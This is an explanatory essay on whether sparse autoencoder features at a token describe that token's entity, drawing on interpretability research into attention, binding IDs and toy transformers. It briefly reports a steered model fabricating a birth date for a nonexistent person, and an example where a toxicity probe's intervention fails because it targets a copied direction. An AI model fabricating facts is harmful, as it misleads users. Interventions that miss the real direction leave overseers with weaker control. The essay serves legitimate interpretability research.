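# When sparse features at one token do not describe that token's entity

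## What the features at a token can and cannot say

Language models turn text into long vectors of numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that makes these vectors readable by rewriting each one as a short list of features. Many of these features match a recognisable concept, such as a city, a programming keyword or the Arabic script. Researchers use the lists to explain what a model produced and to change what it produces next.

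Researchers often pick a word, such as "Bob", list the features active there, find one labeled "Paris", and conclude that the model connects Bob with Paris. That conclusion can be false even if the SAE and the label are both accurate, because the list shows which concepts are present at that point in the text but not whom or what they concern.

### Positions and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token's place in the text is a position, and every position has its own vector. The vector starts as a fixed representation of the token, and each layer of the model in turn adds its output to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and its vector at each position holds 2,304 numbers.

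Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention part computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the matches into weights, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at the querying position. The MLP transforms each position's vector without input from any other position. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the usual generalisation that attention passes information between tokens and the MLPs bring in new information, although some attention heads seem to store facts too. So a concept may be present at the position of "Bob" because the model's weights associate it with that name, or because attention copied it from somewhere else in the text.

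Attention runs in one direction only. In models that predict the next token, a restriction called causal masking keeps each position from drawing on anything later. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, write it as an equation:

$$A(x)_i = A(x_{\le i})_i$$

The activation at position $i$ is the same whether the model gets the whole text $x$ or only the text up to and including $i$.

### From a vector to a list of labels

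An SAE has a single, very wide hidden layer and learns to reproduce its own input. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$ from the vector $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

A decoder then rebuilds the vector from those activations:

$$x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

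Here $W_e$ and $b_e$ are the encoder's weights and biases, $b_d$ is a bias that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_i$ is a unit vector in the direction of feature $i$. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which leaves most features at zero on any one input.

Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion vectors from the MLP of a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Later work moved to the residual stream of much larger models. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models, also replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes Anthropic's 2024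 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, where the largest SAE had 34 million features and only about 100 were active at a time.

The encoder's input is one vector from one position, with no record of what each layer or earlier token contributed. If attention has added information about Paris to the vector at "Bob", the encoder receives only the sum.

Training gives a feature a direction and an activation, and another language model usually writes its label afterwards. According to Grindrod, that model is given the passages that activate the feature at various strengths, especially the strongest, and the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely to come next. Researchers can then check the label, as Bricken and colleagues did in detail for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of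 those where the activation exceeded 5. This is good evidence that Arabic script is present when the feature is strongly active. Such a check compares a feature with the text around it. For a concept like "Paris", it would confirm that the text involves Paris, but the score would be the same whichever entity in the text Paris was linked to.

A label can also overstate what a feature detects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that earlier methods would have labelled as reasoning. For each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning and non-reasoning text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into non-reasoning text, which activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending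 on the configuration. A feature labelled "reasoning" may therefore respond to little more than the word "wait". Even when a label is accurate, the features at a token may not describe that token's entity.

### The bound reading

The constructed example "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in" has eight token positions if each word and the full stop is one token, and "Bob" is at the sixth.

Suppose two SAE features are active at "Bob", one labeled "Paris" and the other "biography". (Grindrod lists a feature like the second in Gemma-2-2B, for biographical information about individuals, particularly their achievements and background.) On the bound reading, the features active at a token describe the entity named there, so Bob has some tie to Paris and the model holds biographical information about him.

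Neither conclusion follows. The text places only Alice in Paris, and attention could have carried the city forward from the fourth position to the sixth. The biography feature would concern the text, a series of statements about where people live, and it might be just as active on "lives" or on the full stop. At the last "in", a city feature could activate because a city is the likely next token, even though no city stands there.

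The features at the first mention of "Alice" cannot draw on this sentence to represent that she lives in Paris, even though she is the only person mentioned who does. "Paris" comes three positions later, and causal masking prevents it from influencing the activations at "Alice". If Alice were a celebrity, the model's weights might supply a city.

A fact about a person needs a subject and something true of that subject, as in LivesIn(Alice, Paris). A feature activation $f_i(x_t)$ is a single number with an index $i$ for the concept and an index $t$ for the position. It has no place for a subject, so the bound reading takes the subject from the token at $t$. A larger activation does not supply the missing subject, since it means only that more of the Paris direction is present.

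Taking all the active features together does not help either. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a sum of feature vectors represents an unordered set. In their example, adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. Similarly, a sum of features for Alice, Bob, Paris and Rome cannot distinguish a world where Alice has Paris and Bob has Rome from one where they have swapped. Chalmers identifies the same limit from philosophy. Running an SAE at every token would give a log of active features, which could include the concepts *Australia* and *hot*, but the log would not contain the way of combining them that the proposition that Australia is hot requires.

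A dictionary could contain a feature for a whole fact, such as "Alice lives in Paris", which would specify the subject. Chalmers allows that some features may correspond to propositions but considers it out of the question that all propositions work this way. Representing every pairing of a thousand names with a thousand cities would require a million features for this one relation, which supports his view. A network could instead track which attribute belongs to which entity by other means, such as duplicate "echo" features for one concept in different roles, or ID vectors that mark an entity and its attribute as a pair, but an ordinary list of labels would not show the pairing.

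In late 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) revived the approach of reading individual neurons instead of SAE features. Neurons don't identify the subject either. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel.

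### Names the model knows

Still, there is good evidence for the bound reading of some features. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that separate entities a model can recall facts about from entities it cannot. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and gave two Gemma 2 models prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if the model got every one wrong, and they dropped the rest.

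They then ran the SAEs on the residual stream at the last token of each entity's name. For every feature they computed a separation score:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

The two terms are the fractions of known and of unknown entities on which the feature is active, so a perfect detector of known entities would score 1. To score detectors of unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. To find general detectors, they took each feature's worst score across the four entity types and kept the feature whose worst score was highest. They excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best detectors were in the middle layers, and scores in the 2B model levelled off around layer 9. One of these detectors is active on "Michael Jordan", and its counterpart is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

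These features also generalized to data that wasn't used to find them. On 283 song titles released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often. The features also affect whether the model refuses to answer. On a sample of 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream raised the 2B chat model's refusal rate to almost 100% for every entity type. Adding the known-entity direction lowered the refusal rate slightly, and in one case the model made up a birth date for a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

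Ferrando and colleagues also found a mechanism that supports the bound reading. Early attention heads merge an entity's name into its last token, and later heads extract attributes from that token and move them to the end of the prompt. Facts about a famous entity therefore collect at the last token of its name, so features there plausibly describe that entity.

This does not carry over very far to Alice and Bob. Each prompt in the main experiment asks about a single entity, so no other entity's attributes could appear at the wrong name. The facts also come from the model's training, whereas Alice's address comes from the text. The researchers picked features that were active on entity names and quiet elsewhere, which gives no information about the dozens of other features that may be active at the same position. Their steering also covered the tokens that close the user's question, so the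 change in refusals is not evidence about the name's position alone. Even in this experiment the feature does not identify the entity, since the same known-entity feature is active on LeBron James and on "Yellow Submarine". The reader has to get the name from the text, and will usually be right because the prompt contains only one entity.

### Features that follow the current token

Many features track the current token, which can also make the bound reading seem safe. Dooms and Wilhelm examined a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to the training data, in which some short sequences are more than a million times as frequent as an arbitrary one, so an SAE can easily remove much of its reconstruction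 error by memorising them. When they ran single tokens through the model with no other context, 76% of the features at layer 8 activated on at least one token.

Stricter definitions give very different numbers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, count a feature as single-token only if the gap between its strongest activation and the next is at least 30% of the strongest, one word accounts for at least 60% of its top 20 activations, and the token is a complete word. In GPT-2 Small, 364 features across all twelve layers pass, equal to 1.48% of the width of one layer, and 91% of them are in the first layer. The figure is 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B. Dropping only the complete-word condition raises the GPT-2 figure to 17.2%. The share also depends on who trained the SAE, and is close to zero in the two models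 with SAEs from another family, LlamaScope.

These results do not really conflict. Many features respond to common tokens, but few respond to only one word. Neither finding gives much support to the bound reading. A feature that responds to the token "Bob" identifies the word, which the reader can already see, and it would be active for any Bob.

Dooms and Wilhelm compared GPT-2's vectors with versions computed from only the last few tokens and found that three tokens generally gave an adequate approximation. In the running example, the last three tokens at "Bob" are "Paris", the full stop and "Bob", so a feature that depends only on neighbouring tokens could bring Alice's city into the list for "Bob".

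### Features as parts of a word's meaning

A more general argument for the bound reading starts from the decoder formula, which approximates the vector at a word as a sum of features. The argument is that the features must then be parts of the vector, and if the vector represents the word, they should also be parts of what the word means in that context. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view and argues against it. The larger dispute is over holism, the thesis that words have their meanings through their relations to other words. If "king" were built from *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, its position relative to "queen" and "prince" might no longer explain its meaning.

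Grindrod answers the argument from addition with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and a modest number of them would be enough to rebuild many words. The columns are parts of the printed sheets, but nobody would call them parts of the words' meanings. Likewise, being able to rebuild a vector from features does not by itself show that the features are parts of a meaning. Grindrod admits that people's ability to interpret features counts in favour of the view that they are, so the rest of the case depends on what features are like.

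There are several reasons to doubt that sparse features are basic units of meaning. Because an SAE is trained to use few features at a time, it may learn odd ones. For example, it may learn "women's names other than Lily" alongside a separate "Lily" feature, so that "Lily" activates one feature instead of two. With a larger dictionary, it may learn "blue square" in place of "blue" and "square". Grindrod also raises a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If you take *colour* away from the meaning of "red", what remains does not seem to be a possible meaning. Features add a further difficulty, since an activation can be halved, and it is hard to say what half of *royal* would contribute to "king". Grindrod concludes that features are better understood as meaningful units alongside words, in the same network of similarities, than as more basic units from which words are built.

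This argument is about word meaning and does not by itself settle which entity a feature concerns. A network could lack atoms of meaning and still store facts about Bob at the token "Bob". But Grindrod's detailed example bears directly on the bound reading. It is the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim", near the start of *Moby-Dick*, run through the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. Grindrod chose it because only four features are noticeably active, which makes it the most favorable case for the composition view.

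The strongest feature, at 45% of its maximum, responds to forms of "grow". Another responds to words ending in "-ing". A third, at 15%, has the human label "Words predicting me/myself/I ?" and an automatic label about the first person and the passage of time, so it concerns either the narrator or the words to come. The last, at 8%, has an automatic label about physical exertion, which does not fit. Grindrod found verbs that go with parts of the body, as in "his knees flexed", among its top activations. The word "mouth" cannot have activated this feature at "growing", because it comes later and causal masking blocks later tokens, although the feature seems to suit a sentence in which the narrator grows grim about the mouth.

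## Features that belong to another entity

In "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in", the city can reach the position of "Bob" only through attention, and one attention head is enough. Leaving out normalisation, the head changes the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ to

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, M x_j$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, with all the weights at $i$ adding up to one, and $M$ is a fixed matrix, the product of the head's value and output matrices.

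Suppose the vector at "Paris" contains the Paris direction $d$ with a strength of 4, and the head gives that position a weight of 0.5. The head then adds $2Md$ at "Bob", and nothing marks where it came from. The queries and keys determine where the head reads, and $M$, which is the same for every position, determines what it writes. A head that attends to the most recent place name would add $2Md$ at "Bob" even if someone else lived in Paris. Later layers can copy the updated vector again, so a concept may pass through several positions before reaching the one a researcher is examining.

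### One concept, two features

The matrix $M$ has a consequence for the features an SAE learns. Wattenberg and Viégas, who pointed out that a plain sum of feature vectors loses order, also described a simple way to keep it. A network can multiply the two vectors by two different fixed matrices before adding them:

$$r = Ax + By$$

Swapping $x$ and $y$ now gives a different result. A network could also leave the current position's vector alone and transform only the copied one:

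$$r = x + Ay$$

This is the attention equation with a single source position, a weight of one, and $A$ in place of $M$.

To see what an SAE makes of such vectors, suppose a network has $m$ concepts, each with its own unit vector $v_i$, and that these vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Let $x$ and $y$ each be a random sum of a few of them, with coefficients $a_i$ and $b_i$ that are one if the concept is present and zero otherwise. Wattenberg and Viégas give each concept a probability of $1/m$, so that a vector contains one concept on average. Substituting both sums into the equation gives

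$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i + \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\, A v_i$$

If $A$ is a random matrix, each $Av_i$ is probably nearly orthogonal to all the original vectors. The data then look like sparse sums of $2m$ unrelated directions, so an SAE trained on many examples of $r$ will probably learn $2m$ features. The SAE receives no information that $v_i$ and $Av_i$ stand for the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features.

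In the running example, the dictionary would contain one Paris feature for the city named at the current position and another for a city that attention brought in. Both would be active in texts about Paris, so an automatic labeler could easily call both "Paris". The shared label would then hide which copy is active, which is part of the information about the subject. A researcher who knew $A$ could tell the copies apart, but would still have to find out how the head chooses its source. If the head always attends to the previous token, the second copy means that the previous token is Paris. It would mean that Bob lives in Paris only if the head attends from a person's name to that person's city.

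Duplicates can also mislead researchers who want to change a model's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a copy of the previous token's vector, transformed by a matrix $A$, to each token. In their example, a researcher trains a probe for toxic content on the last token of each prompt, a harmless function word, and the probe learns only the copied direction $Av_{tox}$. Subtracting that direction from every token leaves the original toxicity direction, $v_{tox}$, in place, so the intervention may do little even though the probe predicts toxicity well.

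Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledged in 2024 that all of this was conjecture. They listed three ways attention departs from the idealised model. Real networks contain nonlinear steps, a single head's matrix has low rank and so can pass on only some directions, and the matrices of different heads need not be nearly orthogonal or far from the identity. The last point matters most for the bound reading. If $A$ leaves the Paris direction almost unchanged, then $Av_i$ is close to $v_i$ and the SAE learns one feature for both cases. The list at "Bob" would then contain the same feature that is active at "Paris".

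### A small transformer with known facts

Wattenberg and Viégas called for experiments on small models that learn to combine features, and a 2026 experiment tested how an SAE performs on such a model. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* summarises the experiment, and a longer write-up, *Investigating Relational Composition*, gives most of the measurements. The researchers trained a transformer with two layers, two attention heads per layer and no MLPs on 16 million synthetic prompts. Each prompt contained five to eight facts, each made of an entity, a relation, a value and a comma. A question then gave a relation and an entity, and the network had to return the matching value. The question put the relation first so that the network could not solve the task by continuing a repeated sequence. The network reached 100% accuracy on test prompts.

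The model had only two layers and no MLPs, so the researchers could follow each piece of a fact. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a variable off an activation vector. Before the first layer, a probe at the comma identified the preceding value with 1.13% accuracy, about chance for 100 values, because the vector there encoded only the comma. After the first layer, the probe was right every time. One of the two heads had copied the value into the comma's position, and the other had copied the entity and the relation, which together serve as an address for the value.

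The network built the address by addition. For each of 1,000 combinations of entity $e$ and relation $r$, the researchers averaged the address vectors and compared the average with a sum of three parts:

$$\text{address}(e, r) \approx \mu + u_e + v_r$$

The first part is common to all addresses, the second depends only on the entity, and the third depends only on the relation. The sum of these parts explained 99.8% of the variance between combinations. The second layer then compared the question with the addresses at all the commas. The correct comma got the highest score in both heads on every test prompt, exceeding the highest-scoring wrong comma by more than 100.

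To test whether the network used the addresses, the researchers copied the correct fact's address to the comma of another fact and left the values where they were. Two commas then matched the question, and the network did not clearly favour either value. When the researchers also corrupted the original address, the network switched to the other fact's value. The difference between the two values' logits, the scores that the network gives possible outputs, changed from 24.46 in favour of the correct value to 24.49 in favour of the wrong one. The network's answer therefore depended on information that linked the value to its owner and was separate from the value itself.

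The researchers then trained SAEs on the output of the head that writes addresses and on the residual stream after the first layer. Each SAE had 1,024 features, of which an average of eight could be active at a time. To score an SAE, they found the single feature that best detected each entity, relation or value, and averaged the F1 scores of these features. F1 combines the share of a feature's activations that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect detector scores 1.

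| What the feature should detect | Where | Best SAE feature (mean F1) | Linear probe (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | residual stream | 0.958 | 100% |
| Entity and relation together | residual stream | 0.195 | 100% |
| Entity | address head | 0.585 | 100% |
| Relation | address head | 0.778 | 100% |

The low score for the full address, near 0.2, is roughly what to expect from a dictionary that lists the entity and relation parts separately. The network adds an entity part to a relation part, so it has no separate vector for each combination, and a good dictionary would not need one either. If the 1,000 combinations come from 100 entities and ten relations, a perfect feature for one entity would be right a tenth of the time as a detector of any one combination, and its F1 score would be about 0.18. The scores for the parts are a clearer sign of a shortfall. Even at the head that writes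 little except addresses, the best feature for an entity often fired when it should not have or failed to fire when it should have, while a probe made no mistakes.

An interpreter who lists the features at the comma after a statement that Alice lives in Paris will find a clear "Paris" and perhaps weaker signs of Alice and of living somewhere. These features all describe neighbouring words rather than the comma. The list omits the link between Alice and Paris, although the network can't answer without it. In this toy task the interpreter could restore the link by hand, because each comma holds information from exactly one fact. A full stop in an ordinary paragraph may hold information from several clauses, and then the list doesn't show which name goes with which place.

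### Tags that mark a pair

Large language models have the same problem, and many solve it partly with tags. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lives. They proposed that the model attaches one tag, which they call a binding ID, to both Alice and France, and a different tag to both Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his. The tags don't depend on the names or countries, so the first pair in any text of this form gets the same tag.

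They tested this mostly on LLaMA-30b by moving activations between texts. In one test, they replaced the activations at "France" with those from the first country in a text about other people and countries, and froze the activations at all other positions. When asked about Alice, the model now gave a high probability to the answer for the new country, while its answer about Bob stayed the same. The country's identity was therefore located at its own token. In a second test, they altered the position signals used by attention so that the two names, or the two countries, swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the pairing of names with countries did not depend on word order. A country moved to a later place did become slightly more probable, regardless of whom it belonged to.

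Feng and Steinhardt next isolated the tags. They assumed that the activation at a country is a sum of a part for the country $a$ and a part for the tag $k$:

$$\Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

If this is right, subtracting the average activation at first countries from the average at second countries, over many texts, cancels the countries and leaves the difference between the two tags. They estimated this difference from 500 samples, then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second to swap the tags. Accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 0.99 to 0.00, because the model answered with the other country for Alice. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect. Swapping the tags on both the names and the countries brought accuracy back to 0.97, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Using random vectors of the same length left accuracy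 at 0.97 or 0.98.

This is close to a direct counterexample to the bound reading. The intervention changed who lives where in the model's answers, but it left the part representing France at the token "France" and the part representing Alice at the token "Alice". A list of the concepts at each token could therefore be the same before and after. The name's position also doesn't need a country feature, since the name and a tag are enough.

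The tags are fairly general. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own tags, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruit, 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 0.47 with tags from a task with real biographies, compared with 0.33 by chance. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and swapping the tags worked more reliably in larger models. In one question-answering task, however, the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding, instead of separate tags.

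Wattenberg and Viégas doubted that an SAE would have a feature for a tag. Only the distance between two tags seems to matter, so a model could in principle use practically random tags in each text, and an SAE would then find no recurring direction to learn. They call information that is present in the activations but hidden from methods like SAEs "dark matter".

Later work found more regularity than that. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used texts that list seven objects and the box each one is in. In one text, the coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M and the map is in Box H. The researchers collected the activations at the box labels and looked for the directions along which these vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction followed the order in which the boxes appear. Dai and colleagues call this an ordering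 ID.

They then moved the activation for Box Z along that direction in equal steps. After one step the model's output placed the stone in Box Z, and after two steps the map. The steps did not match the boxes exactly, since in that example the third step gave the map again and the fourth skipped the coat and gave the string. A box's place in the order seems to correspond to a range of values, and a step may stay inside a range or jump over one. Order and token position usually increase together, so the researchers also built texts that separate them. They repeated a dummy statement about a box before the real ones, which shifts a later box by several tokens but does not change its place in the order of distinct boxes.

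An SAE could plausibly learn a feature for a direction that recurs across texts like this. But its label would be something like "second item in a list", and an interpreter would have to count the items to find the name.

### Longer lists

When a text contains only two or three pairs, their order is nearly enough to explain a model's answers. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order is not enough when the lists are extended to 20 groups. They tested nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using ten tasks in all. Their results suggest that a model combines three signals when it looks up an answer.

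In one of their examples, each signal leads to a different answer. The model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. They replace the vector at the last position with one from a second text, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. If the vector carries the person's place in the list (the positional signal), the model should pick the second item in the first text and answer "jam". If it carries the name in the question (the lexical signal), the model should look up Ann in the first text and answer "ale". If it carries a pointer to the answer itself (the reflexive signal), the model should answer "pie".

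The positional signal dominated for the first and last groups. In the middle of a long list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. It was also less precise there, and the remaining errors clustered around the right place, so a model that relied on it alone would often confuse a person with their neighbours in the list. The lexical and reflexive signals were much more precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula with a term for each of the three signals to the small Gemma model, then compared its predicted answer probabilities with the model's own. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula scored 0.95 on average. Order alone, treated as a pointer to exactly one place, scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for giving all the groups equal probability.

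The reflexive signal exists because attention only moves information forward. In "Tim loves tea", the model can copy "Tim" to "tea" but not "tea" to "Tim", so it can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name that carries information about tea. Instead, the "Tim" token supplies a pointer to itself, which attention copies to "tea" and then to the "tea" in the question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which agree that information about a whole group collects at the group's last entity. Features related to Tim may therefore be active at "tea", where they would count as facts about the drink under the bound reading.

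Gur-Arieh and colleagues also traced the route of the signals by blocking attention between chosen positions. They used statements about objects in boxes, with questions such as "Which box is the medicine in?" Blocking attention from the last position to "medicine" in the question, in layers 11 to 16, reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Blocking attention to both "medicine" and the token after it reduced accuracy to 8%, although blocking attention to the later token alone lowered it by only one point. The last position therefore gets most of the information for the lookup from the queried word, and the model copies some of this information to the following token.

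They then blocked attention from the queried word to earlier tokens. When the answer comes before the queried word in its group, as in a question about what box A contains, the pointer has to reach the queried word from that word's earlier occurrence. Blocking attention to that occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer comes last in the group, the queried word's own identity is almost enough. Accuracy was still 86% when the queried word could not attend to the answer in any layer, and 90% when it could not attend to any entity in the statements.

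Two kinds of binding signal also appear in the queries and keys that attention heads compare. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) used 3,000 texts with nine entities each to find one subspace for order and another for lexical identity. Binding information should be in these vectors if heads use it to select a source. An SAE trained on the residual stream receives the same information mixed with everything else at the position.

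### When the attribute is missing at the name

If "Alice lives in Paris" produces no "Paris" feature at the first mention of "Alice", that is not evidence that the model has failed to connect the two, because the name comes before the city.

A later mention of Alice, as in the question "Where does Alice live?", may not carry the city even though it comes after it. The 90% figure shows that a model can answer correctly when the queried word could not attend to the answer. That word could still attend to the words between the entities, so some of the information may have reached it indirectly. Even so, the most natural explanation is that the model keeps the attribute at or near its own token and retrieves it at the last position, when it needs the answer. In the small Gemma model, the last position gathers the binding signals in layers 16 to 18 and holds the answer after that. A search for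 Alice's city should therefore cover the token "Paris", the punctuation after it and the final position in late layers.

When the "Paris" feature is absent at "Alice", the vector there probably contains little of that feature's direction in that layer, provided that the SAE reconstructs the vector accurately and the feature reliably detects the city elsewhere. An echo feature with another label may still carry the city, or the SAE may spread it over several features. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because the toy transformer's SAEs had no clean feature for many entities that a linear probe identified perfectly.

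Finding a feature at a token also doesn't show that the model assigns it to that token's entity. If the "Paris" feature is active at "Bob", attention may have copied Alice's city there as general context, or the model may have confused two neighbouring people. Such confusion is more likely in the middle of a long list, where the positional signal is blurred. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at how the model uses the feature.

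### Order in the strength of a feature

SAEs can preserve relational information. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports that the toy transformer still solved the task perfectly when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations. The active features together contained the information the network needed, though no single feature represented an address.

A feature's strength can also carry information that its label leaves out. *Order by Scale*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes a small attention-only transformer that has to reproduce two inputs in the right order. In place of a separate matrix for each input, the network uses a weighted sum:

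$$r = \alpha x + \beta y$$

The relative size of the two weights represents the order. If $x$ stands for Alice and $y$ for Bob, then weights of 0.7 on $x$ and 0.3 on $y$ could mean "Alice, Bob", while 0.3 and 0.7 would mean "Bob, Alice". An interpreter who notes only which features are active gets the same list in both cases.

In 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reported on SAEs trained on this network. In one SAE, the activation of a single feature had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the network attended to the first input than to the second. For 98% of the features, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. When the researchers scaled that single feature up or down, the network swapped the order of 49.8% of all its outputs, and of 77.8% of those where the feature was active.

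The strength of this feature's activation carries some information about order, whereas a stronger "Paris" activation does not identify who lives there. The SAE represented the relation, but an analysis that reduced each feature to present or absent would lose it. Printing the activation next to each label would not be enough to recover it, because the interpreter would also have to know that this feature's strength represents order. A label written from the feature's top examples describes only the text at one end of the scale.

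### From toy networks to large models

The two toy networks solved similar problems in different ways. One gave entities and relations their own directions and added them, and the other used relative strength. Which method a network learns evidently depends on the task and the constraints researchers place on it, so neither result necessarily applies to a model trained on ordinary text. *Order by Scale* leaves the search for its mechanism in large models to future work.

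The amount of training data also matters. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to continue ABA or ABB patterns of arbitrary tokens. They then edited the activation that should encode the abstract pattern and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other pattern requires. The answer almost never switched with 200 training examples and always switched with 100,000.

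Vocabulary size had a similar effect. The rate was 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. The networks with 100 tokens solved new examples correctly without using the abstract pattern, so success on new examples does not show that a toy model uses the pattern. Training these networks on ten rules instead of two raised their rate from 5% to 95%, and training them long after they had succeeded eventually raised it too. Architecture mattered much less, and even networks without attention developed the same signs. Li and Webb report that some of the same factors determine whether binding IDs emerge in a task that pairs entities with attributes.

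A toy network trained on too narrow a set of facts might therefore never learn to bind, and its SAE features would be poor evidence about a large model. The address-and-value network was trained on 16 million prompts, which makes this less of a worry, and its researchers showed directly that it uses its addresses. But Li and Webb found that their small networks applied the pattern by rotating vectors in the residual stream, whereas earlier work on large pretrained models had found dedicated attention heads for that step, so the small networks matched the large ones only in the first stage of the computation.

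Large models have a fairly close counterpart to the toy transformer's additive address. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on texts with several facts about each person, for example that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. At each attribute, they looked for its owner's place in the order of people and its relation's place in the order of relations. They could read both from two to five directions in the middle layers. Plotted on the two most important directions, the attributes form a grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation. "Berlin" falls in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

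The grid also affects the model's answers. When Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's activation across the grid, the model's score for that attribute was highest inside the attribute's cell and decreased smoothly outside it. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

Both the toy network and these large models thus store an attribute together with a two-part address for its owner and relation. The toy network's address identifies the entity itself, so a feature for it could in principle be labeled "Alice". The grid in the large models records only whether the owner came first or second, so even a perfect feature for one of its cells would not identify the entity. The toy network stores the attribute and its address at the comma, while Llama and Qwen store them at the attribute's own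 token.

No comparable SAE scores exist for the grid. Dai and colleagues found it with a regression on known positions in the order, and Feng and Steinhardt found their tags by averaging over texts whose pairs they had chosen. Both methods require knowing the right pairing in advance, whereas an SAE has to learn its features without that information. The F1 scores of 0.958 and 0.195 therefore describe only one small network and its dictionary of 1,024 features. They don't estimate how much of the binding information a much larger dictionary would recover from Llama or Gemma.

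## Features that describe the surrounding text

Context features track a property of a whole passage, such as its topic, language or genre, and can be active at any word in it, including a name. They don't concern a particular person in the text, unlike the "Paris" feature at "Bob", which concerns Alice because she lives in Paris.

### Why a name carries the topic

A language model predicts a next token at every position, and the best prediction usually depends on the kind of text. After "Bob", a likely next word is "lives" in an English text and "habite" in a French one. The choice between a full stop and a question mark depends on whether the sentence is a question. Court reports and fairy tales also continue differently after the same name. Attention therefore helps the model if it copies this information to every later position, including names. Because of causal masking, a position can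 reflect the topic only once the text so far has revealed it.

In a news report on a murder trial, a "violent crime" feature may be active at the names of the victim, the defendant and the judge. Reading the feature as a description of the person named would wrongly imply that the judge took part in violent crime. In a French novel, a "French" feature may be active at an English character's name because the book is written in French. Features for emotional tone can likewise stay active in neutral text that follows an emotional passage.

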